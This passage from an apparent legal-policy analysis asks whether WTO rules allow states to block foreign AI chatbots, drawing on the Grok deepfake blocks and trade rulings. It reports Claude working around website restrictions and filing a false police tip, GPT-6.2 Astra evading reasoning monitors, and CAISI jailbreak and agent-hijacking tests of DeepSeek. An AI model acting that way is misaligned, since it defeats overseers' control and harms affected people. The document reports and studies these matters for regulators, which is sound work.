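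In independent testing, someone other than the developer evaluates the model. The Commission may appoint outside experts and require access to a model through its programming interface or even its source code. The state needs skilled testers, and the developer has to reveal valuable secrets. The protection depends on what the tests can detect. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

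Licensing requires every developer to get approval before release. This delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, but it means officials examine a model before the public is exposed to it. Since August 2023, China has required most public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it alongside the SAFE AI Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None of the three was law in early December 2026, but all would let the government block dangerous models. If Congress passed one, the United States would find it awkward to argue abroad that blocking a dangerous model is never necessary.

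A government could suspend the whole service until the developer repairs the fault. This protects the public in the meantime, but how much it restricts trade depends on how long the repair takes. Indonesia's block on the discussion site Reddit lasted 11 years, according to Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026). A panel would be unlikely to treat a suspension of that length as mild just because the government called it temporary.

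A permanent ban offers the most protection against a service that no repair could make acceptable, but it shuts the developer out of the market and denies users all the service's benefits. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020 and made the ban permanent the following year. A permanent ban on a chatbot would be hard to defend if developers routinely fix the kind of fault that prompted it.

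This order reflects the effect on a single developer, and it can change when a panel considers the whole market. Licensing restricts a developer less than suspension does, provided the developer can get a licence. But licensing all models may restrict much more trade than suspending one faulty chatbot, so a complaining government could hardly propose it as a less restrictive alternative to that suspension.

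### The Grok blocks of January 2026

In January 2026, three countries blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available through his social network, X. They restored access within weeks. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Grok's image generator included a "spicy mode" for adult content. Users had been making sexualised images of real women and of children. Shortly before the first block, Grok limited image generation and editing to paying users, but critics said this did not fully solve the problem.

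Indonesia was the first to block Grok, on 10 January. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation. Marketing-Interactive's *Indonesia officially blocks Grok as AI deepfake scrutiny intensifies across markets* (2026) explains that under this regulation platforms must keep prohibited content off their systems and must not help it spread. The ministry preliminarily found that Grok lacked adequate controls against pornography made from real photographs of Indonesians, and it summoned X to explain. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens", a statement that would help Indonesia prove its moral aim.

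Malaysia tried a less restrictive measure before it blocked Grok. Its communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards against content that might break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that X, in its replies, relied mainly on users to report misuse. The regulator considered this insufficient because it did not address the risks in the tool's design. It described the block as "preventive and proportionate" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

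On 15 January, X announced technical measures to stop all users, including paying ones, from using Grok to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to stop Grok generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where such images are illegal, and said xAI was doing the same in the separate Grok app. The Philippines still imposed its own block the next day. It lifted the block on 21 January after an inter-agency technical assessment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). The Star's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that the developer had told the country's cybercrime centre that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation".

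Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access to Grok two days later, subject to continued monitoring. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that they did so after X confirmed that it had added safeguards. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). X had sent the ministry a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter enforcement and a procedure for handling incidents. The ministry said it would keep checking these measures and could block Grok again, according to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

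| Country | Block began | Restoration began | Days | Basis for restoration |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 | Written commitments, with continued checks |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 | Confirmed safeguards and assurances, with monitoring |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 | Technical assessment and commitments |

Other governments left Grok online. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue and, if a court agreed, a block. The British government moved to make it a crime to supply tools for creating nude images without consent. Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026) reports that France's ambassador for AI, Clara Chappaz, hoped for swift judicial action and would not confirm whether France would block Grok. In November, two American state attorneys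 general sued Musk's companies, arguing that the companies had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching the chatbot (The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)).

No government challenged these blocks at the WTO. If the United States had, the best alternative it could have proposed would have been an order to disable the editing of real people's photographs. X's announcement on 15 January suggests that this was technically possible, and such an order would have left users free to use Grok for anything else.

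For the first few days of its block on Grok, Malaysia would have had a good argument that no milder measure was available. A state can have a foreign chatbot blocked on its networks, but only the developer can switch off one function inside it. Malaysia had sent notices demanding safeguards, and X had offered a system for reporting images after someone had made them. The law did not require Malaysia to send the notices before blocking Grok, but they are useful evidence that the milder measure was unavailable while X refused to provide it.

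That answer became weaker once X announced its changes. A panel would probably allow regulators some time to check that the changes worked, but the Philippines needed only five days. Indonesia began restoring access 17 days after the announcement, relying on a letter. The United States could reasonably have asked what protection Indonesia gained by keeping its block for the last nine of those days, when Malaysians were already using Grok again.

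The British investigation is weaker evidence of a less restrictive alternative, because the chatbot stayed online while officials investigated. A state that wants to stop the images immediately has chosen a higher level of protection than an investigation alone provides. It is also unclear how much the blocks contributed to X's change of policy, since X faced criticism and investigations in several countries at the same time.

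### Certifying the developer's home country

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues propose certifying countries instead of models. A new international organisation would check whether each government supervises its AI developers to an agreed standard. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee air safety.

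A complaining government might argue that a block would be unnecessary if its own oversight were certified. At present, the blocking state could dismiss this as theoretical, because the organisation that would issue the certification does not exist and one state cannot create it alone. A promise to negotiate such a system would fail for the same reason as the consultations in the betting dispute.

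The complaining government could instead propose that the blocking state recognise the complainant's oversight of the developer. The European Union does something similar when it lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection it considers adequate. Recognition would be a realistic alternative only if the developer's home country had inspectors with access to the company's staff, training records and unreleased models. Those inspectors could find faults that a foreign regulator testing only the finished chatbot would miss.

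Whether country certification is less restrictive than a block depends on how much the block covers. Certification would be less restrictive than a ban on all foreign models, since developers from certified countries could sell freely. But it might restrict far more trade than a block on one chatbot, because it would shut out every developer in an uncertified country, including those with safe models.

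A more basic objection to both certification and independent testing is that no test can yet assure that a model is aligned. A government could compare itself to the European Union in the seal dispute and argue that strict certification is impossible and lenient certification nearly useless. This argument is serious if the government fears a model that hides its behaviour from inspectors. It is much less convincing for visible faults such as sexual deepfakes, which a regulator can test for without determining whether the model is aligned in general.

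A government that argues no test can show a foreign model is aligned would also have to explain why it permits domestic models, since the same would be true of them. The complaining government does not have to offer proof of alignment, because its proposed alternative need only match what the block achieves.

Instead of a ban, the complaining state could propose limiting access to vetted businesses that monitor the model's use and can shut it off. That might be enough for a model whose mistakes people can notice and correct. The blocking state would have a stronger reason to refuse if it could show that the model might copy itself to other computers before anyone shut it off.

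## What evidence of model risk a tribunal would want

To defend a block on a particular AI model, a government usually has to prove what the model does, for example that it helps people write malware. WTO panels have judged evidence about cancer and seal hunting, but never about the behaviour of an AI model. The older cases still give a fair idea of how much proof a panel would expect.

### How panels handle facts

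Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's agreement on procedure, requires panels to make "an objective assessment of the facts of the case". In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, the Appellate Body said that a panel should neither repeat the government's investigation from the beginning nor simply accept its conclusions.

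Between these extremes, panels have a lot of freedom in how they weigh evidence. In the betting dispute, Antigua complained that the panel had relied solely or mainly on American evidence and had not discussed some of the evidence Antigua submitted. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that the panel had discretion to decide how much weight to give the evidence, and that Antigua had given no examples of the panel exceeding that discretion. A government defending an AI block should therefore put its best evidence before the panel, because it will have little chance of changing the factual findings later.

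In its notice of appeal, Antigua accused the panel of "giving total deference to the findings of United States authorities" and said that the United States had submitted no evidence of money laundering, fraud or underage gambling involving services from Antigua. The Appellate Body left the panel's findings in place, so official statements can be strong evidence if the other side does not effectively contradict them. An AI developer's home government would probably be better prepared than Antigua was, since it could draw on the developer's engineers and test results.

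Article 13 also lets a panel itself seek information and technical advice from any person or body, but it must first tell the government of the country where they are based. For example, it could ask a developer for test records. It can set up a formal expert group, which may not include officials of the governments in dispute and normally excludes their citizens unless both sides agree. In a dispute between the United States and China, these limits would exclude many of the people who know most about advanced models. Panels more often question experts individually instead.

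Those experts must be impartial. In *US–Continued Suspension* (2008), a sequel to the hormone dispute, the panel consulted two scientists who had taken part in the international hormone evaluations that the European Communities disputed. The Appellate Body held that this was unfair to the European Communities, because the scientists were in effect reviewing their own work. By the same reasoning, a panel should not ask someone who designed a government's AI tests whether those tests were sound.

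The 2008 ruling also limited how far a panel may second-guess a state. The panel had to decide whether the European risk assessment rested on respectable scientific evidence and coherent reasoning, not whether it was correct. That standard comes from the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which does not cover chatbots, and GATS does not require a formal risk assessment. A panel might still borrow the standard, since its members are unlikely to want to decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous. The standard would help a regulator that wrote down its tests of the model and its reasoning before imposing the block.

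### From remote betting to one named model

Antigua also argued that the betting panel should have examined evidence about Antiguan companies. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in paragraph 330 of its report, because the United States had not cited the services' foreign origin as a reason for concern. The US evidence concerned remote betting from any source, and US laws did not, on their face, distinguish between suppliers from different countries.

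The evidence probably has to match the scope of the ban. If a state banned every chatbot that offers romantic companionship to children, it could rely on research about such chatbots in general, and would not need to show that a particular South Korean chatbot had harmed anyone. But a state that bans one named model is claiming that something is wrong with that model, which general research cannot prove. The Appellate Body has not ruled on such a ban, though it would be odd if a state could single out a company without evidence about its product.

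A ban on all models from one country would need evidence that the danger is linked to the country of origin. A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a good reason for more thorough testing but weak evidence for a ban, because the fact that ordinary tests may miss a difference does not prove that one exists.

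### Four things to prove

To defend a ban on one model, a state would have to prove that the harm exists, that this model causes or enables it, that the version the public uses does so, and that the ban reduces the harm. Evidence that is strong on one point may be useless on another. The grades below are rough estimates of how a panel would probably treat each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | The harm exists | This model causes or enables it | The public version does so | The block reduces it |
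|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Strong | Strong if logs identify the model | Strong if members of the public were using it | Weak, unless incidents fell after the block |
| Developers' system cards | Fair | Strong | Fair | Very weak |
| Government evaluations | Fair | Strong | Depends on the version tested | Fair if they also test likely replacements |
| Independent tests | Fair | Fair to strong | Depends on the version tested | Fair if they also test likely replacements |
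| Expert consensus | Strong for familiar harms | Weak | Very weak | Weak |

Incident records are the best evidence when they exist. When Indonesia blocked Grok, sexualised images that users had made with the public version were circulating. A state with evidence like that hardly needs laboratory tests. But some incident records are newspaper stories based on one person's account, and for those a panel would want the conversation itself or the company's logs.

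A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and known faults. Because the developer wants to sell the model, a panel has good reason to believe it when it reports a fault, but less reason when it reports finding no problems. The card may also describe a version that the developer later changed, before or after release.

Independent tests come from universities, non-profit groups and security companies. Their quality varies more than that of government evaluations, and a panel would want to know who paid for each test. But independent tests can be very persuasive if several groups with different interests get the same result.

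The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the closest thing to an expert consensus. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It would help a state prove that criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks. It also reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of human control is. It does not establish whether one company's chatbot is safe enough to sell in a particular country.

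A model may explain how to make a poison, but blocking it achieves little if the same explanation is on the first page of a web search. Evidence that a model "enables" harm should therefore address what researchers call "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. Until testers agree on methods, a state should at least compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with ordinary search tools.

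### The American tests of DeepSeek

The best-known government comparison of foreign and domestic models dates from September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

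Two of the results concern security. The hijacking tests measured how often AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, followed an attacker's malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running on the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulated environment. CAISI also used a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's refusals, and R1-0528 then responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

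These figures are strong evidence that the DeepSeek models were easier to misuse. They do not prove that the harm exists outside the laboratory, because no real person lost a password. A state would have to add police or company records to show that. The figures also do not show directly how DeepSeek's own app behaves. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies rather than the developers' online services, and an app may have filters that the downloaded model lacks.

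The comparison does help show whether a block would reduce the harm, because it covers models that users might switch to. Suppose users sent R1-0528 1,000 malicious requests using the jailbreak. At the rates CAISI measured, it would answer 940. If a block moved everyone to the American models, those would answer 80, a fall of 91%. But DeepSeek's models are free to download. If half the requests went to private copies and half to the American models, the total would be 510 (470 from the copies and 40 from the American models), a fall of only 46%.

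Later tests show why a state should not reuse these results against other Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on a model from another Chinese company, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even after a jailbreak. However, it never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

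On a separate test of how well models could build such attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. If a government said it was blocking GLM-5.2 because of its hacking ability, China could point out that the American models scored higher. The government could answer that CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this test and that the public versions had them on. It would then be objecting to missing safeguards rather than hacking ability, and would need different evidence.

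### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, while staff were testing it or using it for their own work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

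In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This evidence differs from the DeepSeek comparison in almost every respect. It records what happened, without a control group, so it cannot show whether other companies' models do the same thing less often. But the actions were real, and the developer identified the model and had little reason to exaggerate. A panel would probably accept that Claude sometimes works around restrictions on live websites.

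A government that blocked Claude because of this report would have more trouble with the remaining points. The incidents occurred inside Anthropic, so the government would have to show that the versions Anthropic sells to the public behave the same way when customers give them similar tools. It would also have to explain what the block achieves. Blocking Claude in Indonesia would not have prevented incidents like these, because an agent that Anthropic is testing in the United States could still reach a website in Jakarta. Anthropic's suspension of internet access dealt with the cause more directly.

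A panel might also hesitate to let a state rely on a voluntary disclosure alone. If governments blocked companies that report their mistakes but not those that stay silent, companies would report less. No WTO rule makes voluntary disclosures inadmissible, but a careful regulator would ask competing developers for the same information before blocking a service.

### What a complaining government would attack

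A model may recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of this than earlier models. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Test awareness mostly hurts a complaining government that offers good test results as proof of safety, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. But the complainant can also use it to challenge a bad result, by arguing that the model recognised the scenario as artificial and went along with it. The blocking state could reply with tests that closely resemble ordinary use, or with records of real conversations.

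The number of attempts testers make matters just as much. If each attempt to jailbreak a model has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A regulator that made 10 attempts on a domestic model and 100 on an equally secure foreign one could therefore make the foreign model look about six times worse. In a public contest that CAISI reported on, participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, so the fact that someone hijacked a model is weak evidence for blocking it.

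Less obvious testing conditions can also affect results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without its developer's recommended prompt. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' additional filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. CAISI explained that this matched how people would run GLM-5.2 on their own computers, and warned that tests of the developer's online service might give different results. The choice is reasonable for judging the downloaded model, but it would be a serious weakness if a government used the results to block the online service.

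A model can pass a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a cybersecurity exercise by finding the answer online. A panel would want transcripts as well as scores, so that its experts could check for cases like these. Scores from different reports may also not be comparable. When CAISI (2025) tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship, it used a larger set of questions than in the DeepSeek tests and warned against comparing the scores directly.

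Models also change faster than tribunals resolve trade disputes. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST gives 14 August as the release date of its successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI's assessment of the older model was just over five weeks old by then. A complaining government could argue that evidence about an old version no longer supports a block. But updates can also make a model more dangerous. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. The safest course for a blocking state is to name the version it tested, retest after important updates and lift the block if the fault is gone.

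The complainant would certainly question the testers' independence. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Part of CAISI's job is to help secure American leadership in AI. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning in October 2026 to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The House Homeland Security Committee's report also recommends building an "American Alternative" to Chinese models, which a complainant would quote as evidence of a commercial motive.

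CAISI's national interest does not make its measurements wrong. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. It also found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and its willingness to publish results favourable to a foreign competitor makes its criticisms of foreign models more credible.

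Tests by a second country help more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint British and American evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the study did not name. China might object that nobody can check scores for unnamed models and that Britain is an American ally. A result from Brazil or Singapore would be harder to dismiss.

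Secret evidence causes a further problem. CAISI keeps some benchmarks private because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, and the House report has a classified annex. GATS does not require a state to hand over confidential information if disclosure would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. But the blocking state bears the burden of proof, and a panel cannot give much weight to a test that neither it nor the other side can examine. The Appellate Body also held in 1999, in a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, that a panel may draw adverse conclusions when a government refuses to provide information. A state could compromise, for example by letting the complainant's experts inspect a sample of test questions under supervision.

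### What a regulator may demand to see

A state could gather better evidence if it could look inside the model, but some trade agreements limit this. GATS has no clause on source code, the instructions that programmers write. The CPTPP trade agreement prohibits a government from demanding access to foreign-owned source code as a condition for importing, selling or using the software. The prohibition covers mass-market software, which probably includes a chatbot with millions of users, but not software for critical infrastructure, such as a model built to run one country's power grid.

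The CPTPP lets a government require changes to source code so that software complies with the law, but it has no express exception for a regulator that only wants to inspect the code. The USMCA protects both source code and algorithms expressed in it, but allows regulators to demand them for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator investigating a particular incident could use this exception, but a rule requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before entering the market would probably not qualify. The public morals exception, which both agreements incorporate, might still justify such a rule.

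These clauses may matter less for AI than they appear to. Much of a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and it is doubtful whether weights count as source code. Safety test records and incident reports are not source code. A regulator can also send a model thousands of questions and record its answers without seeing the source code. Often, the most useful things for a regulator to request are a version of the model without its outer filters and the company's own test results.

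Article 39 of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property requires states to protect valuable trade secrets against dishonest commercial practices, but it does not generally stop a regulator from demanding information. The main risk is that officials might pass a foreign developer's secrets to a domestic competitor. A state that stores the material securely and uses it only for safety testing would have a good answer to this concern.

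If a developer refuses a lawful request, the regulator should record the refusal. The refusal would help explain why the state had to rely on outside tests, though it would not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

A government that fears losing control of a very capable model has no incident records to cite, because such a catastrophe has never occurred. It has to rely on theory, laboratory experiments and the opinions of experts who disagree with each other. Two rulings on health show how much a state can do with evidence of that kind.

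In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that a state may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A panel need not decide according to where most of the evidence points, and the state need not quantify the risk. This would help a government worried about loss of control, since several of the most respected AI researchers share the concern. But France did not really need a minority opinion, because all four of the panel's experts agreed that the asbestos was dangerous, and people had been dying from it for decades.

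*EC–Hormones* is closer to the AI problem, and the European Communities lost it. The Appellate Body accepted that governments often act cautiously when harm may be irreversible, and that a risk assessment may consider how people really behave as well as laboratory results. But the European studies showed only that the hormones could, in general, cause cancer. They did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that such meat might cause one case of breast cancer per million women, but the Appellate Body gave this little weight because he had not based it on his own research into those residues.

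A paper showing that advanced AI models could in theory resist a shutdown resembles the general cancer studies, and a famous scientist's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster resembles the expert's estimate about meat. To support a block on one model, the state would need research on that model, or at least on closely related ones. A panel could be more lenient under GATS than under the food safety agreement, but it would still want evidence connecting the theory to the product.

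Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, but argue that the possible harm is so great that even an uncertain risk calls for regulation.

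A blocking state could cite this argument to show that its aim is important, but the argument would not settle the case. In the hormone dispute, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, and held that the principle did not override the requirements of the food safety agreement. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state could fulfil its duty to regulate AI without blocking a particular foreign chatbot, for example by inspecting domestic developers or negotiating a treaty.

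A moral aim may make the risk easier to prove. Under the seal ruling, a state need not prove a risk to its public morals. A government could therefore argue that it is wrong for a company to expose people to even a small chance of catastrophe without their consent. It would have to show that its society holds this standard and that the company took such a risk, but not that a catastrophe was likely. The company might, for example, have released a model after seeing signs in its own tests that the model resisted shutdown. The public order ground does not make proof easier in this way, because it requires a serious threat.

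Under either argument, the state must still prove that its block contributes to its aim, which may be the hardest part of a case about catastrophic risk. Suppose the blocking country provides 2% of a developer's revenue, and the developer loses that income but keeps training and running the model at home. If the model escaped human control there, it could reach the blocking country over the internet, even if nobody in that country had ever been able to use the chatbot.

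The state would have a better case if it feared that its own companies would connect the model to power stations or hospitals, because banning those uses would directly reduce the danger. It could also argue that its people refuse to pay for reckless development, much as Europeans did not want to buy seal products. A block serves that aim only if the state also refuses to pay for equally reckless development at home.

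## Whether the ban is applied evenly

A government can prove its block is necessary and still lose under the opening clause, as the United States did over betting and the European Union did over seal products. Under this clause, the panel looks at whether some countries fare worse than others without a good reason. For example, if the government blocked a foreign chatbot for encouraging self-harm, the panel would ask how the government had treated other chatbots with the same fault.

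In the seal ruling, the WTO Appellate Body repeated an earlier statement that the defending state's burden here is "a heavier task" than showing that a measure fits one of the listed exceptions. A panel also need not wait for officials to abuse a rule, because the rule's design may show that they could.

### Like conditions, discrimination and the reason for it

The clause compares countries where "like" or "the same" conditions prevail, and only conditions relevant to the measure's aim count. The European Union pointed out that the Inuit in Greenland had better-organised sales networks than the Inuit in Canada. The Appellate Body did not see why this mattered, since seal hunting raised the same welfare concerns in both places. A government that admitted Canadian chatbots but blocked Indian ones could argue that only Canada inspected models before release, if that were true, but it could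 not rely on Canada being a more important trading partner.

Discrimination usually means treating countries differently where similar conditions prevail, and one of those countries can be the blocking state itself. But a state can also discriminate by imposing one inflexible rule on countries whose circumstances differ, as the WTO's Appellate Body found the United States had done with shrimp imports.

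Discrimination defeats the defence only if it is arbitrary or unjustifiable, so the panel examines the reason for it. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres but exempted its Mercosur partners because a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. Brazil may have had good reason to obey that tribunal, but the reason was unrelated to the ban's aim of protecting people from tyre fires and mosquitoes, and the exempted imports undermined that aim. In the seal dispute, the European Union argued that the reason for discriminating need not always be connected to the measure's aim. The Appellate Body accepted that other factors could matter but treated this connection as one of the most important.

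### American bets on horse races

The United States argued that its betting laws did not discriminate, because they prohibited remote betting by American and foreign companies alike. It did not also argue that any discrimination was justified, though it could have. Antigua therefore only had to find some kind of remote betting that American companies could offer and foreign ones could not.

Antigua first tried to show that prosecutors enforced the laws unevenly. It named four American companies that it said took remote bets without being prosecuted, and an Antiguan operator that had modelled its business on one of them and was convicted. The United States produced statistics showing that most of its prosecutions concerned betting entirely within the country. The panel called the evidence inconclusive and ruled against the United States, but the WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding.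 It held that the panel could conclude little from a few cases without knowing how many suppliers there were, whom prosecutors usually pursued and why they had left some companies alone. Without that information, the panel should have relied on the wording of the laws, which was neutral.

Antigua did better with the Interstate Horseracing Act, which allows off-track betting businesses to accept bets across state lines, including bets placed "via telephone or other electronic media", where the states involved permit them. Antigua argued that this exempted American companies, but not foreign ones, from the ban on remote betting. The United States replied that the Act was a civil statute and could not repeal older criminal laws without expressly saying so. The panel did not find this persuasive. The Appellate Body left the weighing of the evidence to the panel, and the United States lost because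 it could not clear up an ambiguity in its own laws.

A government could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose it blocks foreign chatbots under a child-protection law, while a newer law to promote the domestic AI industry allows registered local companies to offer experimental chatbots to the public. Even if local lawyers believe that the child-protection law still applies to those companies, the complaining government could point to the apparent exemption. The blocking state could prevent this by including a sentence in the newer law saying that child-protection rules apply to everyone.

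The Appellate Body helped defending states in one respect by letting the panel compare remote betting only with other remote betting, because remote betting raised particular concerns. By the same reasoning, a state that blocked a foreign companion chatbot would have to explain how it treated domestic companion chatbots, but probably not how it treated domestic translation software.

### Inuit hunts and seal welfare

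To qualify for the European Union's indigenous exception, a hunt had to be traditional and contribute to the community's subsistence, and the community had to use at least part of the products itself. None of these conditions concerned how the seals died. The European Union said it wanted to soften the ban's effect on indigenous people. The WTO Appellate Body replied that the European Union had not shown why this aim prevented it from doing more for the seals' welfare in those hunts, which could cause the same suffering that Europeans objected to.

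The conditions were also vague. The law did not define "subsistence", and at the hearing the European Union could not confirm whether the community had to use part of each seal, part of each hunt's catch or part of a season's catch. The bodies that issued certificates therefore had wide discretion, and products from essentially commercial hunts could have entered the European market under the exception.

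In practice, only Greenland benefited. The European Union said this was because Canadian Inuit had not applied, and the Appellate Body agreed that a purely private choice would not count as discrimination by the European Union. But it was not persuaded that the European Union had made "comparable efforts" to help the Canadian Inuit. Danish customs, for example, had accepted certificates from Greenland's authorities before any Greenlandic body had the recognition the law required.

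The European Union changed its law in October 2015 to take account of the ruling, according to the European Parliament's *Trade in seal products*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/1775* (2015) keeps the ban and the indigenous exception, but now requires indigenous hunters to have "due regard to animal welfare" and not to hunt primarily for commercial reasons. The European Commission can limit or prohibit sales of products from a hunt if there is evidence that the hunt is mainly commercial. The regulation also removes the exception for hunts to manage marine resources, because such hunts were hard to distinguish from large commercial ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2015)45* (2015) says that its experts were working with Canadian experts on a certification system so that Canadian Inuit could also use the indigenous exception.

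These changes answer each of the Appellate Body's main criticisms, though no WTO tribunal has ruled on the amended law. The welfare condition is fairly weak because it takes the community's way of life into account. The regulation's preamble also describes the moral concern differently, stating that traditional indigenous hunts do not trouble the public the way commercial hunts do. If a panel accepted this, the exception would fit the ban's aim much better.

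A government could fix an uneven AI ban in a similar way. If it had exempted small domestic developers from a safety test because they could not afford the test, it could replace the exemption with a cheaper test that covered the same dangers and was also open to small foreign developers.

### Sea turtles and fair procedure

*US–Shrimp* (1998) concerned a different exception, for conserving natural resources, which has the same opening clause. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and the United States required its own trawlers to use devices that let turtles escape. It banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

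The WTO Appellate Body found that American officials in practice demanded essentially the same programme of every country, without considering local conditions. They also excluded shrimp from the waters of uncertified countries, even if it was caught with proper turtle excluder devices. This was hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, because that shrimp could have been caught with no more danger to them than American shrimp.

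The United States had also treated exporting countries unequally in less obvious ways. It negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate with the complainants. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to introduce the devices, while others had four months. The shorter deadline resulted from an American court's order, but the Appellate Body held that a state is responsible for its courts' actions.

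The procedure was unfair too. A country seeking certification had no formal opportunity to answer arguments against it. If officials refused certification, they gave no notice or reasons, and the country could not appeal. The Appellate Body described the process as "singularly informal and casual".

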